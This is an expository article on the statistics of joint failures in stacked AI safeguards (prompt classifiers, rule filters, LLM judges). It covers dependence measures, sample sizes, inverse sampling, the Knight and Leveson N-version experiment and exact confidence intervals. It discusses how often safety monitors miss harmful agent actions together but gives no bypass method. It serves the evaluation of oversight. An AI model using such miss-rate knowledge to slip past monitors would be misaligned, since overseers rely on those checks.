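# Sample sizes needed to estimate dependence between two rare binary failure events

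## Two safeguards, four outcomes and the measures of dependence

Developers of AI systems rarely rely on a single protection. Around a language model they may put a classifier that screens incoming prompts, a filter made of fixed rules, another model that acts as a judge, and sometimes a human reviewer behind all of these. Each of these is a safeguard, and a harmful input must get past all of them to do harm. With two safeguards, the chance of that depends on how often each one fails and on whether they tend to fail on the same inputs, which statisticians call dependence. Dependence is hard to estimate when failures are rare, because an evaluator may run thousands of inputs without seeing both safeguards fail together.

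The usual argument for stacking safeguards relies on multiplying their failure rates. If two safeguards each let through 1% of attacks, the pair should let through 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. This holds only if the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one safeguard makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate the importance of independence with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures coincide perfectly, so that the nine extra techniques add no protection.

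Security researchers have mostly assumed the favourable case. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) cites operational guidance that recommends stacking defences and gives as its reason that different defences probably make uncorrelated mistakes. That argument is based on how dissimilar the mechanisms look.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested a rule filter and four language-model judges on 560 written-out agent actions that a safeguard ought to block, counting an escalation to a human reviewer as a catch. The rule filter missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss about 1.4% of the actions, and they did both miss 1.3%, or 7 actions. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would be expected to miss 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%, or 29 actions, which is nearly five times as many. Seven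 joint misses is a small count, and Yang does not claim to have established independence even for the rule filter. The actions were not adapted to defeat the safeguards, so these rates do not describe how the safeguards would perform against a determined attacker.

### The table

A trial is one harmful input or action that an evaluator shows to both safeguards, recording for each whether it failed. Every trial ends in one of four ways, and the counts fit in a two-by-two table:

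| | Second safeguard fails | Second safeguard holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguard fails | a | b | a + b |
| First safeguard holds | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | n |

Both safeguards must receive the same input. In red-teaming, testers often craft a separate attack against each defence and then compare which harmful requests got through. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that different prompts then beat the two defences, so the number of requests that got through both is not the count a in the table.

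The table gives the two separate failure rates, p₁ = (a + b)/n and p₂ = (a + c)/n, and the joint failure rate, a/n. If the failures are independent, the true joint failure rate is p₁p₂, so an evaluator should expect about np₁p₂ joint failures in n trials. Each measure of dependence compares joint failures with this benchmark on a different scale.

The simplest measure is the conditional failure rate, a/(a + b), which is the share of the first safeguard's failures on which the second also fails. Swapping the safeguards gives a/(a + c), which is different unless they fail equally often. If the safeguards are independent, the second's conditional failure rate equals its overall failure rate, because the first's failure gives no information about the second's.

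The observed-to-expected ratio, R = (a/n)/(p₁p₂) = an/((a + b)(a + c)), is the joint failure rate divided by the product of the two separate failure rates. Estimating the joint rate by multiplying the separate rates gives a result that is off by a factor of R.

The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. The odds that the second safeguard fails are a to b when the first has failed and c to d when the first has held. Dividing a/b by c/d gives the odds ratio, ad/(bc).

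The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, with 1 for a failure. In terms of the counts it is (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

### One example on four scales

Take a population in which each safeguard fails on 1% of trials and both fail on 0.1%. Out of 100,000 trials, 100 would be joint failures, 900 would be failures of the first safeguard alone, 900 of the second alone, and on 98,100 both would hold. The measures come out as follows (calculated):

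| Measure | Formula | Value under independence | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional failure rate | a/(a + b) | 1% (the separate rate) | 10% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | an/((a + b)(a + c)) | 1 | 10 |
| Odds ratio | ad/(bc) | 1 | 12.1 |
| Phi coefficient | (ad − bc)/√((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | 0 | 0.09 |

All four describe the same population. Once the two separate failure rates are known, any one of the measures fixes the others, and the conversions from R are short:

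- conditional failure rate of the second safeguard = R × p₂
- phi = (R − 1) × √(p₁p₂/((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)))
- odds ratio = R × (1 − p₁ − p₂ + Rp₁p₂)/((1 − Rp₁)(1 − Rp₂))

The odds ratio, often used as a stand-in for R when events are rare, is close to R only if the conditional failure rate is also low. Here the approximation is tolerable, with an odds ratio of 12 and an R of 10. If the safeguards still failed 1% of the time each but shared half their failures, R would be 50 and the odds ratio 197.

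In this example, the first safeguard alone lets through 1% and the pair lets through 0.1%, a tenfold improvement. If the safeguards failed independently, the improvement would be a hundredfold. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that positive dependence reduces the benefit of a second safeguard but does not eliminate it, as long as the second blocks some of what the first lets through. Positive dependence also does not prove that the safeguards share a defect, because inputs that are hard for every safeguard are enough to make failures coincide.

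### Why a weak-looking phi can hide a tenfold excess

A correlation of 0.09 would strike most readers as negligible. The reason it is not negligible here shows up in an identity that Alotaibi and Ahmed write out for two safeguards facing the same input:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + phi × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Multiplying the two failure rates gives the joint failure rate only when phi is zero. When both safeguards fail at the same small rate p, the first term is p squared and the second is close to phi times p. At p = 1%, the first term is 0.0001 and the square root in the second is 0.0099, so a phi of 0.09 adds about 0.0009, nine times the joint failure rate expected under independence. As a rule of thumb, the second term is larger than the first once phi exceeds p. At p = 1%, a phi of 0.01 is enough to about double the joint failure rate.

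It follows that a phi has no fixed meaning in terms of risk. Each row below has the same phi, 0.09, and differs only in how often the safeguards fail (calculated):

| Failure rate of each safeguard | Conditional failure rate | Observed-to-expected ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 1.09 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 10.0% | 10 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 9.2% | 92 | 111 |

In real data, Yang's two judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions, including 29 that both missed, which gives an odds ratio of about 15 and a phi of 0.43. The odds ratio is close to the 12 in the example above, while phi is nearly five times as large. But the ratio of actual joint failures to the number predicted by multiplying the two failure rates is smaller, at 4.7 compared with 10. Ranking the two pairs by phi therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by this ratio.

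When the two failure rates are equal, phi is the fraction of the distance from independence to complete overlap. In the example, the conditional failure rate would be 1% under independence and 100% under complete overlap, and it has moved 9% of the way between them. Because the starting rate is so low, this small move raises it about tenfold, to roughly 10%.

### The ceiling and the floor on phi

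With unequal failure rates even that reading goes. Two safeguards cannot share more failures than the better one has, so phi cannot reach 1 unless they fail equally often. If p₁ is the smaller rate, the largest possible phi is

√(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁)))

Suppose the first safeguard fails on 1% of trials, the second fails on 10%, and the second fails whenever the first does. Phi is then 0.30, even though adding the second safeguard to the first prevents no additional failures.

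Yang had planned to treat two safeguards as practically independent if phi was reliably below 0.30, and applied the same check to the judges as a control. One pair of judges passed despite an odds ratio of 8.5, which disqualified the threshold under the rules fixed in advance. The ceiling on phi explains much of this result. One of those judges missed 1.4% of the actions and the other missed 17%, and at those rates phi cannot exceed about 0.27 (calculated), so the pair would have passed even if their misses had overlapped completely.

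One way to correct this is to divide phi by the largest value the two failure rates allow, as Yang also does. For positive dependence, this gives Cole's coefficient, which equals 1 whenever every failure of one safeguard coincides with a failure of the other.

Phi also has a lower limit. When the two failure rates add up to less than 1, its minimum is −√(p₁p₂/((1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))), which it reaches if the safeguards never fail together. This minimum is −0.25 when both failure rates are 20% and about −0.01 when both are 1%, and it approaches zero as failures get rarer. So when failures are rare, even two safeguards that never fail on the same input, the best possible case, have a phi close to 0, its value under independence.

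### An old quarrel over the same table

Statisticians have argued about these tables for more than a century. *The Phi-coefficient, the Tetrachoric Correlation Coefficient, and the Pearson-Yule Debate* (Ekström, 2011) recounts how George Udny Yule and his former teacher Karl Pearson fell out over smallpox records that cross-tabulated vaccination with survival. Yule favoured measures that take the categories as they stand, among them a coefficient now called Yule's Q, which rescales the odds ratio (OR) to run from −1 to 1 using the formula Q = (OR − 1)/(OR + 1). Pearson assumed that continuous quantities, such as the severity of an attack, lay behind the categories, and estimated the correlation between those quantities. This is the tetrachoric correlation, which differs from phi. Yule objected in 1912 that the dead "are all equally dead". Pearson and his colleague David Heron replied a year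 later with nearly 200 pages, calling Yule's coefficient wholly fallacious. Today's choice between odds-based and correlation-based measures goes back to this exchange, although phi belonged to neither camp alone, and Yule was among those who proposed it.

Modern writers still disagree about how much the choice of measure matters. Ekström thinks it matters rather little, because at given failure rates phi and the tetrachoric correlation rise and fall together and are zero at the same point. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, think it matters a good deal. They require a measure of dependence to reach 1 whenever the rarer event happens only alongside the more common one. Phi fails that test because, in their account, it measures how close two events are to being the same event. In their example, the Leicester smallpox epidemic of 1892–93, 2 of 199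 vaccinated patients and 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients died, which gives a phi of 0.23 and a Q of 0.86.

For rare failures, their argument is sound but isn't enough to determine which number to report. Yule's Q and Cole's coefficient both meet their requirements, but in the population with 1% failure rates, Q is 0.85 and Cole's coefficient is 0.09, the same as phi because the two rates are equal. An evaluator who wants to know the risk of a stack is probably better served by the joint failure rate and the observed-to-expected ratio, which can be interpreted without knowing what counts as a strong correlation. The odds ratio is useful for other reasons, mainly that its upper limit does not change with the failure rates.

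### Two thousand trials and no joint failure

So far the true rates were known, but an evaluator has only counts. When failures are rare, a typical result is that each safeguard fails 20 times in 2,000 trials, but never on the same trial. The table is then a = 0, b = 20, c = 20, d = 1,960.

Cell a, the number of joint failures, is zero. The conditional failure rate, the observed-to-expected ratio and the odds ratio are therefore also zero, because each has a in its numerator. Yule's Q is −1, its minimum. Taken literally, these values would mean that the safeguards are perfectly complementary. But phi is −400/39,600, or about −0.01, which looks like no relationship.

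Neither impression is well supported. Each safeguard failed on 1% of the 2,000 trials, so under independence the expected number of joint failures is 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.2, and the probability of seeing none is 0.9999 raised to the power 2,000, or about 82%. Zero joint failures is therefore the usual result for independent safeguards in a test of this size, and is no sign that they compensate for each other's weaknesses.

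Ekström defends phi with a case much like this one. If two rare events are independent and happen not to coincide in a sample, a phi near zero is close to the truth, while a coefficient of −1 is as far from it as possible. This argument is fair but limited. With separate failure rates of 1%, phi cannot fall below −0.01, and it takes that value in any test without a joint failure, whatever the true dependence. In the population with ten times the joint failures expected under independence, the true phi is 0.09, which also looks close to −0.01.

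That population could well have produced this table. With a true joint failure rate of 0.1%, an evaluator should expect two joint failures in 2,000 trials, but would see none in about 14% of such tests. Seeing none is therefore about six times as likely under independence as under a tenfold excess, which is some evidence for independence but not enough to support a claim about safety.

A single trial in 2,000 can also change the estimates substantially. Suppose one of the first safeguard's 20 failures had fallen on a trial where the second failed too, so that the counts were 1, 19, 19 and 1,961. The observed-to-expected ratio would rise from 0 to 5 and the odds ratio from 0 to 5.4, while phi would rise to 0.04. The safeguards would then appear to fail together five times as often as if they were independent, rather than less often. More stable estimates require more joint failures and therefore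 many more trials. Until a joint failure is observed, statisticians have several competing ways to handle the zero.

### Intervals and what coverage means

Because a single estimate can swing like this, evaluators report an interval with it. An interval is a range of plausible values for the unknown quantity, which a fixed method computes from the data at a stated level, commonly 95%. If the evaluator repeated the whole test of 2,000 trials many times with fresh inputs and computed an interval each time, the share of intervals that contained the true value would be the method's coverage. The stated level is the coverage the method is meant to achieve. The evaluator cannot tell whether any one interval contains the true value.

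When events are rare, a confidence interval's actual coverage can differ greatly from its stated coverage. Most introductory textbooks calculate a 95% interval as the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error of a rate r is √(r(1 − r)/n). If a test finds no joint failures, the observed joint failure rate and its standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0. That interval excludes every nonzero joint failure rate, even though the test would usually find no joint failures if the true rate were small but above 0.

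If the true joint failure rate is 0.1%, about 14% of tests end without a joint failure. The intervals from those tests all miss the true rate, so actual coverage is about 86% instead of the reported 95%. If the safeguards are independent and the true rate is 0.01%, about 82% of tests end without a joint failure, and coverage falls to about 18%.

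## The case for running enough ordinary paired trials

These problems all come from having too few joint failures, and the most direct remedy is to run more trials. The evaluator draws harmful inputs at random from the population expected in use, runs both safeguards on each one, and continues until the two have failed together often enough to give a stable estimate.

Running enough ordinary paired trials is attractive because it requires few assumptions. The evaluator doesn't need a theory of why the safeguards fail, an assumption that results on unusually hard inputs carry over to ordinary ones, or a correction for an empty cell. One table gives both the joint failure rate, which is the risk that matters, and every measure of dependence. If the sample is random, the only remaining error is due to chance, and the evaluator can calculate how large it is likely to be.

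### Why joint failures set the precision

The calculation is easiest with the logarithm of the odds ratio, which is a sum of four terms: ln a − ln b − ln c + ln d. A count of rare events with expected value m has a standard deviation of about √m, so its relative error is about 1/√m. A small relative error in a count is nearly the same thing as an absolute error in its logarithm, so the variance of the logarithm is about 1/m. Adding up the four cells gives

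variance of ln(odds ratio) ≈ 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

The four counts are not quite independent, because they must add up to n. Fixing the total lowers the variance of each logarithm by 1/n and gives each pair a covariance of −1/n. These corrections cancel exactly because two of the logarithms are added and two are subtracted. Statisticians usually name the formula after Woolf, whose 1955 paper on blood groups and disease is cited in Edwards (1957), *A Note on the Practical Interpretation of 2 × 2 Tables*.

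The smallest cell count contributes most to the variance of the log odds ratio. In a worked example from Switzerland Omics, the four counts are 141, 420, 928 and 13,525, and the standard error is 0.103. The cell with 141 accounts for two thirds of the variance, although the table holds about 15,000 observations.

The imbalance is much greater when failures are rare. If two independent safeguards each fail on 1% of 100,000 trials, we expect 10 joint failures, 990 failures of each safeguard alone, and 98,010 trials with no failure. The reciprocals of these four counts are about 0.1, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.00001, so the ten joint failures account for 98% of the variance. More trials therefore improve the estimate almost entirely by adding joint failures.

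The standard error is therefore close to 1/√a. A 95% interval for the log odds ratio extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which on the original scale means dividing and multiplying the estimate by the same factor, k. Setting ln k equal to 1.96/√a and solving for a gives a simple rule:

joint failures needed ≈ (1.96/ln k)²

Estimating the odds ratio to within a factor of 2 takes about 8 joint failures, compared with about 23 for a factor of 1.5 and 77 for a factor of 1.25. For example, with 8 joint failures and an estimated odds ratio of 3, the interval would run from about 1.5 to 6.

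### From joint failures to trials

Under independence the four reciprocals add up to 1/(np₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), so the number of trials is (1.96/ln k)² divided by p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂). The table gives the results for two independent safeguards that fail equally often (calculated):

| Failure rate of each safeguard | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
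| 10% | 1,000 | 2,900 | 9,500 |
| 1% | 82,000 | 240,000 | 790,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 23 million | 77 million |

Each tenfold fall in both failure rates multiplies the number of trials needed by about a hundred. This number depends mainly on the product of the two rates, so pairing a very good safeguard with a weak one doesn't help much if the product stays the same. With failure rates of 0.1% and 10%, an evaluator would need about 89,000 trials for a factor of 2, slightly more than for two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time.

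The test takes fewer trials when the failures are positively dependent, because joint failures are then more common. If two safeguards each fail on 1% of trials and fail together ten times as often as under independence, about 10,000 trials are enough to estimate the odds ratio to within a factor of 2. The estimate then requires about ten joint failures instead of eight, because the cells b and c are small enough to add noticeably to the variance. If the safeguards fail together only twice as often as under independence, the evaluator needs about 42,000 trials. This is a point in favour of ordinary sampling, since more dangerous overlaps take fewer trials to measure.

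The examples in software for planning such studies tend to involve common events. statpsych's *size.ci.oddsratio* (2025), an R function, computes a sample size from the two separate rates, a guess at the odds ratio and the desired ratio of the interval's upper limit to its lower limit. Its documentation gives a sample size of 356 for rates of 30% and 20%, an odds ratio of 5.5 and an upper limit 3 times the lower. Woolf's formula gives about 360 for the same inputs, and about 28,000 if only the rates change, to 1% each.

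### How rough these numbers are

Woolf's formula is a large-sample approximation that assumes the logarithm of the joint count is roughly normal. That assumption is doubtful at a count of 8, poor at 2 and meaningless at 0. Exact intervals avoid this approximation but are usually wider.

Chance also affects how many joint failures the test produces. An evaluator who runs 82,000 trials on two independent safeguards with 1% failure rates expects about eight joint failures, but has about a 57% chance of getting at least eight. The chance of getting four or fewer is about 9%. With four, the interval extends by a factor of 2.7 in either direction, compared with a factor of 2 for eight.

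Satten and Kupper (1990), in *Sample size determination for pair-matched case-control studies*, deal with this by choosing the smallest sample for which the interval has a stated probability of being narrow enough. Their tables are for medical studies that match each patient with a control, but the same principle applies here. To have a 90% chance of at least eight joint failures in this example, the evaluator would need about 118,000 trials (calculated).

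### Why 385 trials are not enough

The usual sample-size calculation for a correlation gives a far smaller number. When the true correlation is near zero, its estimate has a standard error of about 1/√n, so estimating it to within 0.1 takes (1.96/0.1)², or about 385 trials. Applying this calculation to phi seems to avoid the need for a much larger sample.

At failure rates of 1%, however, a margin of 0.1 is wide enough to include both independence and eleven times as many joint failures as independence predicts. In 385 trials, the evaluator would expect only 0.04 joint failures under independence. Even if the expected number were eleven times that, about two thirds of such tests would contain no joint failure. Reducing the margin to 0.01, which at these rates separates independence from a doubling of joint failures, raises the number of trials to about 38,000. The normal approximation behind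 the recipe is still poor at that size.

### Detecting an excess, measuring it and ruling it out

The number of trials needed depends on what the evaluator wants to establish. An epidemiology textbook from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, describes two ways to choose a sample size. A researcher can plan for power, which is the chance that a significance test will detect a difference of a given size, or for precision, which means making the confidence interval narrow enough. Researchers have mostly planned for power, according to *Planning Study Size Based on Precision Rather Than Power* (Rothman and Greenland, 2018), which gives formulas for planning by precision instead. For safeguards, a third aim is to show that any dependence is small, which is probably what a developer cares about most.

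Detecting dependence requires the fewest trials. Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1% of trials, and the evaluator wants to know whether they fail together ten times as often as they would if they were independent. In 3,000 trials, the expected number of joint failures is 0.3 under independence and 3 under a tenfold excess. The evaluator can decide in advance to declare an excess if there are two or more joint failures. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, this rule has a 3.7% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real tenfold excess.

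The standard test statistic, a z-score, can mislead at such counts. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* to compare programs written by language models. Taking the number of tests that each program fails as given, they divide the difference between the observed and expected numbers of joint failures by its standard deviation. In the earlier example of 20 failures each in 2,000 trials, independence predicts 0.2 joint failures, with a standard deviation of 0.44. A single joint failure gives a z-score of 1.8, which has a one-sided probability of 3.5% on the normal curve, but the actual probability of at least one joint failure under independence is 18%. With so few expected joint failures, an evaluator should calculate the probability directly.

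Detecting an excess also gives little information about its size. If the 3,000 trials produce two joint failures and 28 failures of each safeguard alone, the estimated odds ratio is 7.5, but the 95% interval from Woolf's formula runs from 1.7 to 33.

Measuring the size of the dependence takes the larger numbers of trials already given for the odds ratio, or somewhat fewer if the observed-to-expected ratio is used instead. When failures are rare, the variance of the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio is about 1/a − 1/(a + b) − 1/(a + c). Estimating this ratio to within a factor of 2 therefore takes about 78,000 trials under independence, compared with 82,000 for the odds ratio, and about 6,500 with a tenfold excess, compared with 10,000.

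Ruling out a problem requires the most trials. Failing to detect an excess of joint failures does not show that there is none. Even with a fivefold excess, 3,000 trials would produce fewer than two joint failures 56% of the time. The evaluator needs an equivalence test, which means assuming that the dependence is unacceptably large and checking whether the data contradict that. For a stack of safeguards, only the upper limit matters, because failing together less often than expected is an advantage.

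Suppose the evaluator wants to show that the observed-to-expected ratio is below 2. In 100,000 trials, we would expect 20 joint failures if the ratio is 2 and 10 if the safeguards are independent. If a pair passes only with 12 or fewer joint failures, a pair with a true ratio of 2 would pass 3.9% of the time and an independent pair 79% of the time. Woolf's formula gives about 130,000 trials for a similar test, so 100,000 is a reasonable round figure. That figure assumes the safeguards are independent. If the true ratio were 1.5, showing that it is below 2 with the same power would take roughly half a million trials.

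### Stopping after a fixed number of joint failures

To choose n under any of these plans, the evaluator needs to know roughly how often the safeguards fail together, which is what the test is meant to find out. If the evaluator's guess is ten times too high, the test will produce only a tenth of the joint failures it needs.

The solution is to fix the number of joint failures instead of the number of trials. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the statistics for this method, now called inverse sampling, because he was interested in counting blood cells. *Inverse Statistical Variates* (1945) describes how he used a haemacytometer, a slide for counting cells under a microscope, stopping after he recorded a fixed number of cells. A red-teamer can likewise stop after, say, the eighth joint failure.

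If testing stops at the m-th joint failure, on trial n, the last trial is always a joint failure. The estimate m/n therefore overstates the joint failure rate by a factor of about m/(m − 1), or 14% when m is 8. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proved that (m − 1)/(n − 1) is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repeated tests.

The main advantage is that m alone controls the relative error. The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) applies the method to rare fish species and tabulates the standard error as a percentage of the estimate. The standard error is at most about 40% with 8 catches, 35% with 10, 24% with 20 and 14% with 50, however rare the species is. In the report's example, a fishery stops counting when it catches its twentieth rare fish, at a total catch of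 10,000. The estimated share is 19/9,999, or about 0.19%, with a standard error of 24% of that figure.

No fixed number of trials can offer the same guarantee, because for any n there is some event so rare that the test will probably miss it. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) argues for sequential sampling for this reason, with the data determining when to stop. It builds on inverse sampling to estimate the odds of a single event with a chosen relative accuracy.

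If two safeguards each fail in 1% of trials, stopping at the eighth joint failure takes 80,000 trials on average when the failures are independent, 8,000 when joint failures are ten times as frequent as independence predicts, and 800 when the safeguards always fail together. The evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which case applies. In the independent case, the test would also record about 800 failures of each safeguard, enough to estimate each failure rate with a relative error of a few percent, so nearly all of the uncertainty in the ratio of observed to expected joint failures comes from the joint failure count.

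The length of such a test is hard to predict. Under independence, the eighth joint failure would occur after about 40,000 to 131,000 trials in 90% of tests. Most evaluators would therefore set a maximum number of trials, and a test that reaches it with only a few joint failures loses the promised precision. Evaluators also have to fix the stopping rule beforehand, because someone who stops whenever the safeguards look independent will tend to report too little dependence.

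### A million tests of 27 programs

The best-known example of this approach comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. As with stacked safeguards, the expected gain depends on the versions failing independently. Until the 1980s, engineers mostly assumed the versions would fail independently.

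For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, all using the same specification, and produced 27 versions. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs for each input with those of a carefully checked reference program. Any discrepancy or crash counted as a failure. The testing used fifteen computers at various times between May and September 1984.

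The versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. A recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives 127 joint failures expected under independence, about a tenth of the number observed. Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.5, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level. They used a normal approximation, which is unreliable for very low failure rates, but Shape of Code notes that this makes no difference when the gap is this large.

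The result drew sharp criticism, mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their critics had no data on independence. The three rival studies they compared had used 32, 100 and 1,000 inputs, and none had reported a test of whether failures were independent. A NASA experiment with 20 versions and 921,000 inputs had tested for independence and also rejected it.

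The very large test therefore answered the general question. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and they did not claim that extra versions were useless. Within those limits, no plausible statistical objection could explain away the 1,255 coincident failures.

The same million trials produced very different results for different pairs of versions. Version 3 failed on 2,297 inputs and version 20 on 936. They failed together on 325, when independence would predict about two. Woolf's formula gives a confidence interval for their odds ratio that extends only about 15% either way. Version 20 also failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 failed on, so adding it as a check on version 8 would have caught none of those failures.

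Most pairs, though, gave little information about dependence. Knight and Leveson published the joint failures for all 162 pairs with one version from each university. In 90 of these pairs both versions failed at least once, but 54 of the 90 had no joint failures, and for each of those 54 the expected number under independence was below one (calculated from their failure counts). The experiment could reject independence decisively because it pooled hundreds of pairs. An evaluator with only two safeguards has one pair, and if both rarely fail, even a million trials may reveal little about their dependence.

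The same problem arose in a recent replication with better programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents and obtained 48 versions that passed the initial 200 tests. On a million inputs they counted 429 coincident failures, compared with 115 expected under independence. But 27 of the versions never failed, and phi is undefined for any pair that includes such a version. This ruled out 615 of the 761 pairs written in different programming languages. In 81 of the remaining 146 pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

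### The cost of better safeguards

The weakness of this approach is that it needs more trials as the safeguards improve. If a developer cuts both failure rates from 1% to 0.1%, measuring an independent pair to within a factor of 2 takes 8 million trials instead of 82,000. Knight and Leveson could run a million because a computer generated the inputs and a reference program graded the outputs. Red-team trials may need people to write and grade them, so far fewer are feasible when testing AI safeguards. The calculations also assume that every trial is a fresh random draw, so a batch of near-identical attacks would provide less information than its size suggests.

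Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, made the strongest form of the objection that such tests take too long. They considered aircraft and nuclear systems that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. In one example, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, the system would be far less safe than the independence calculation suggests, yet a 100-year test would most likely produce no coincident failure. They concluded that experiments can show independence to be false for unreliable systems but can never establish it for extremely reliable ones.

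This argument is weaker for safeguards that fail on 1% of inputs, where an automated test of 100,000 trials is large but possible. It is hard to answer when the failure rate is 0.1% or lower. At those rates, a developer can still hope to detect a severe overlap. Detecting a tenfold excess at 0.1% with the same 80% power takes about 300,000 trials, but showing that the ratio is below 2 would take about 10 million.

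## Exact and approximate intervals for the joint failure rate and the odds ratio

Few evaluators can run millions of trials, so most will see only a handful of joint failures or none. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable at such counts, and statisticians disagree about what its replacement should achieve. Some insist that a 95% interval must contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is, and a safety claim seems to need that guarantee more than most claims do. Others think intervals with this guarantee are needlessly wide and prefer ones whose coverage is close to 95% on average, even if it is lower for some true values.

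In the earlier example, each safeguard failed on 20 of 2,000 trials, and the two never failed together. The joint failure rate was 0 out of 2,000, and the second safeguard's failure rate given that the first failed was 0 out of 20. Both are single proportions, the easiest case for computing an interval.

### Intervals for a single proportion

Clopper and Pearson published the usual exact interval in 1934. A 95% interval allows 5% error, which this method splits equally between the two limits. The upper limit is the failure rate at which the binomial probability of the observed number of failures or fewer is 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which the probability of the observed number or more is 2.5%.

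With no failures in 20 trials, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 16.8%, the true rate p at which the probability of no failures, (1 − p)²⁰, equals 2.5%. An evaluator who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% error probability on that side, which lowers the limit to 13.9%. The second safeguard fails on 1% of all trials, so its failure rate on inputs that get past the first could still be almost 14 times as high as independence predicts.

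The rule of three approximates the one-sided 95% upper limit on the joint failure rate p when n trials produce no joint failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. This gives 0.15% for 2,000 trials and 15% for 20 trials, where the exact limit is slightly lower at 13.9%.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, approximates the binomial distribution with a normal curve. The 95% interval contains every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The standard error is calculated from p, as √(p(1 − p)/n), whereas the textbook interval calculates it from the observed rate. After no failures in n trials, the upper limit is the p that equals z standard errors, which is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval and 1.645 for a one-sided 95% limit.

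The mid-P interval is a compromise that follows the exact method but counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of more extreme results. With no observed failures, no result is more extreme on the low side, so the upper limit of the two-sided 95% interval is the rate p at which half of (1 − p)ⁿ equals 2.5%, which is also the exact one-sided 95% upper limit.

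Upper 95% limits after no failures (calculated):

| Method | 0 of 20, two-sided | 0 of 20, one-sided | 0 of 2,000, two-sided | 0 of 2,000, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 16.8% | 13.9% | 0.184% | 0.150% |
| Mid-P | 13.9% | 10.9% | 0.150% | 0.115% |
| Wilson | 16.1% | 11.9% | 0.192% | 0.135% |

When no failures are observed, Wilson's two-sided 95% upper limit is lower than the exact one for 20 trials and higher for 2,000, with the order changing at about 46 trials. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives both formulas. For a large number of trials n, the limits are about 3.84/n for Wilson and 3.69/n for the exact interval. Wilson's one-sided limit is lower than the exact one for any number of trials.

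### Why no method covers exactly 95%

A test of 20 trials has only 21 possible results, so coverage changes in jumps. Suppose the true failure rate is 5%. The exact two-sided interval contains 5% after 0, 1, 2 or 3 failures and misses it after 4 or more, which gives a coverage of 98.4%. The Wilson interval starts at 5.2% after 3 failures, so it misses 5% after 3 failures too, and its coverage is 92.5% (calculated). Half of the exact interval's allowance for error goes unused here, because even a test with no failures gives an upper limit of 16.8%, so the interval can't lie entirely below 5%.

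Agresti and Coull make the main argument for aiming at the average. Most people who use confidence intervals, they suggest, understand 95% as a long-run success rate over many different problems, and few think of it as a worst case. They therefore averaged the coverage over all true rates from 0 to 1, giving each rate equal weight:

| Method | 15 trials | 30 trials | 50 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
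| Exact | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| Mid-P | 96.4% | 95.8% | 95.5% | 95.3% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| Textbook | 81.9% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 92.2% |

At the tested sample sizes, between 5 and 100 trials, the Wilson interval's coverage was closer to 95% than the exact interval's for more than 90% of true rates.

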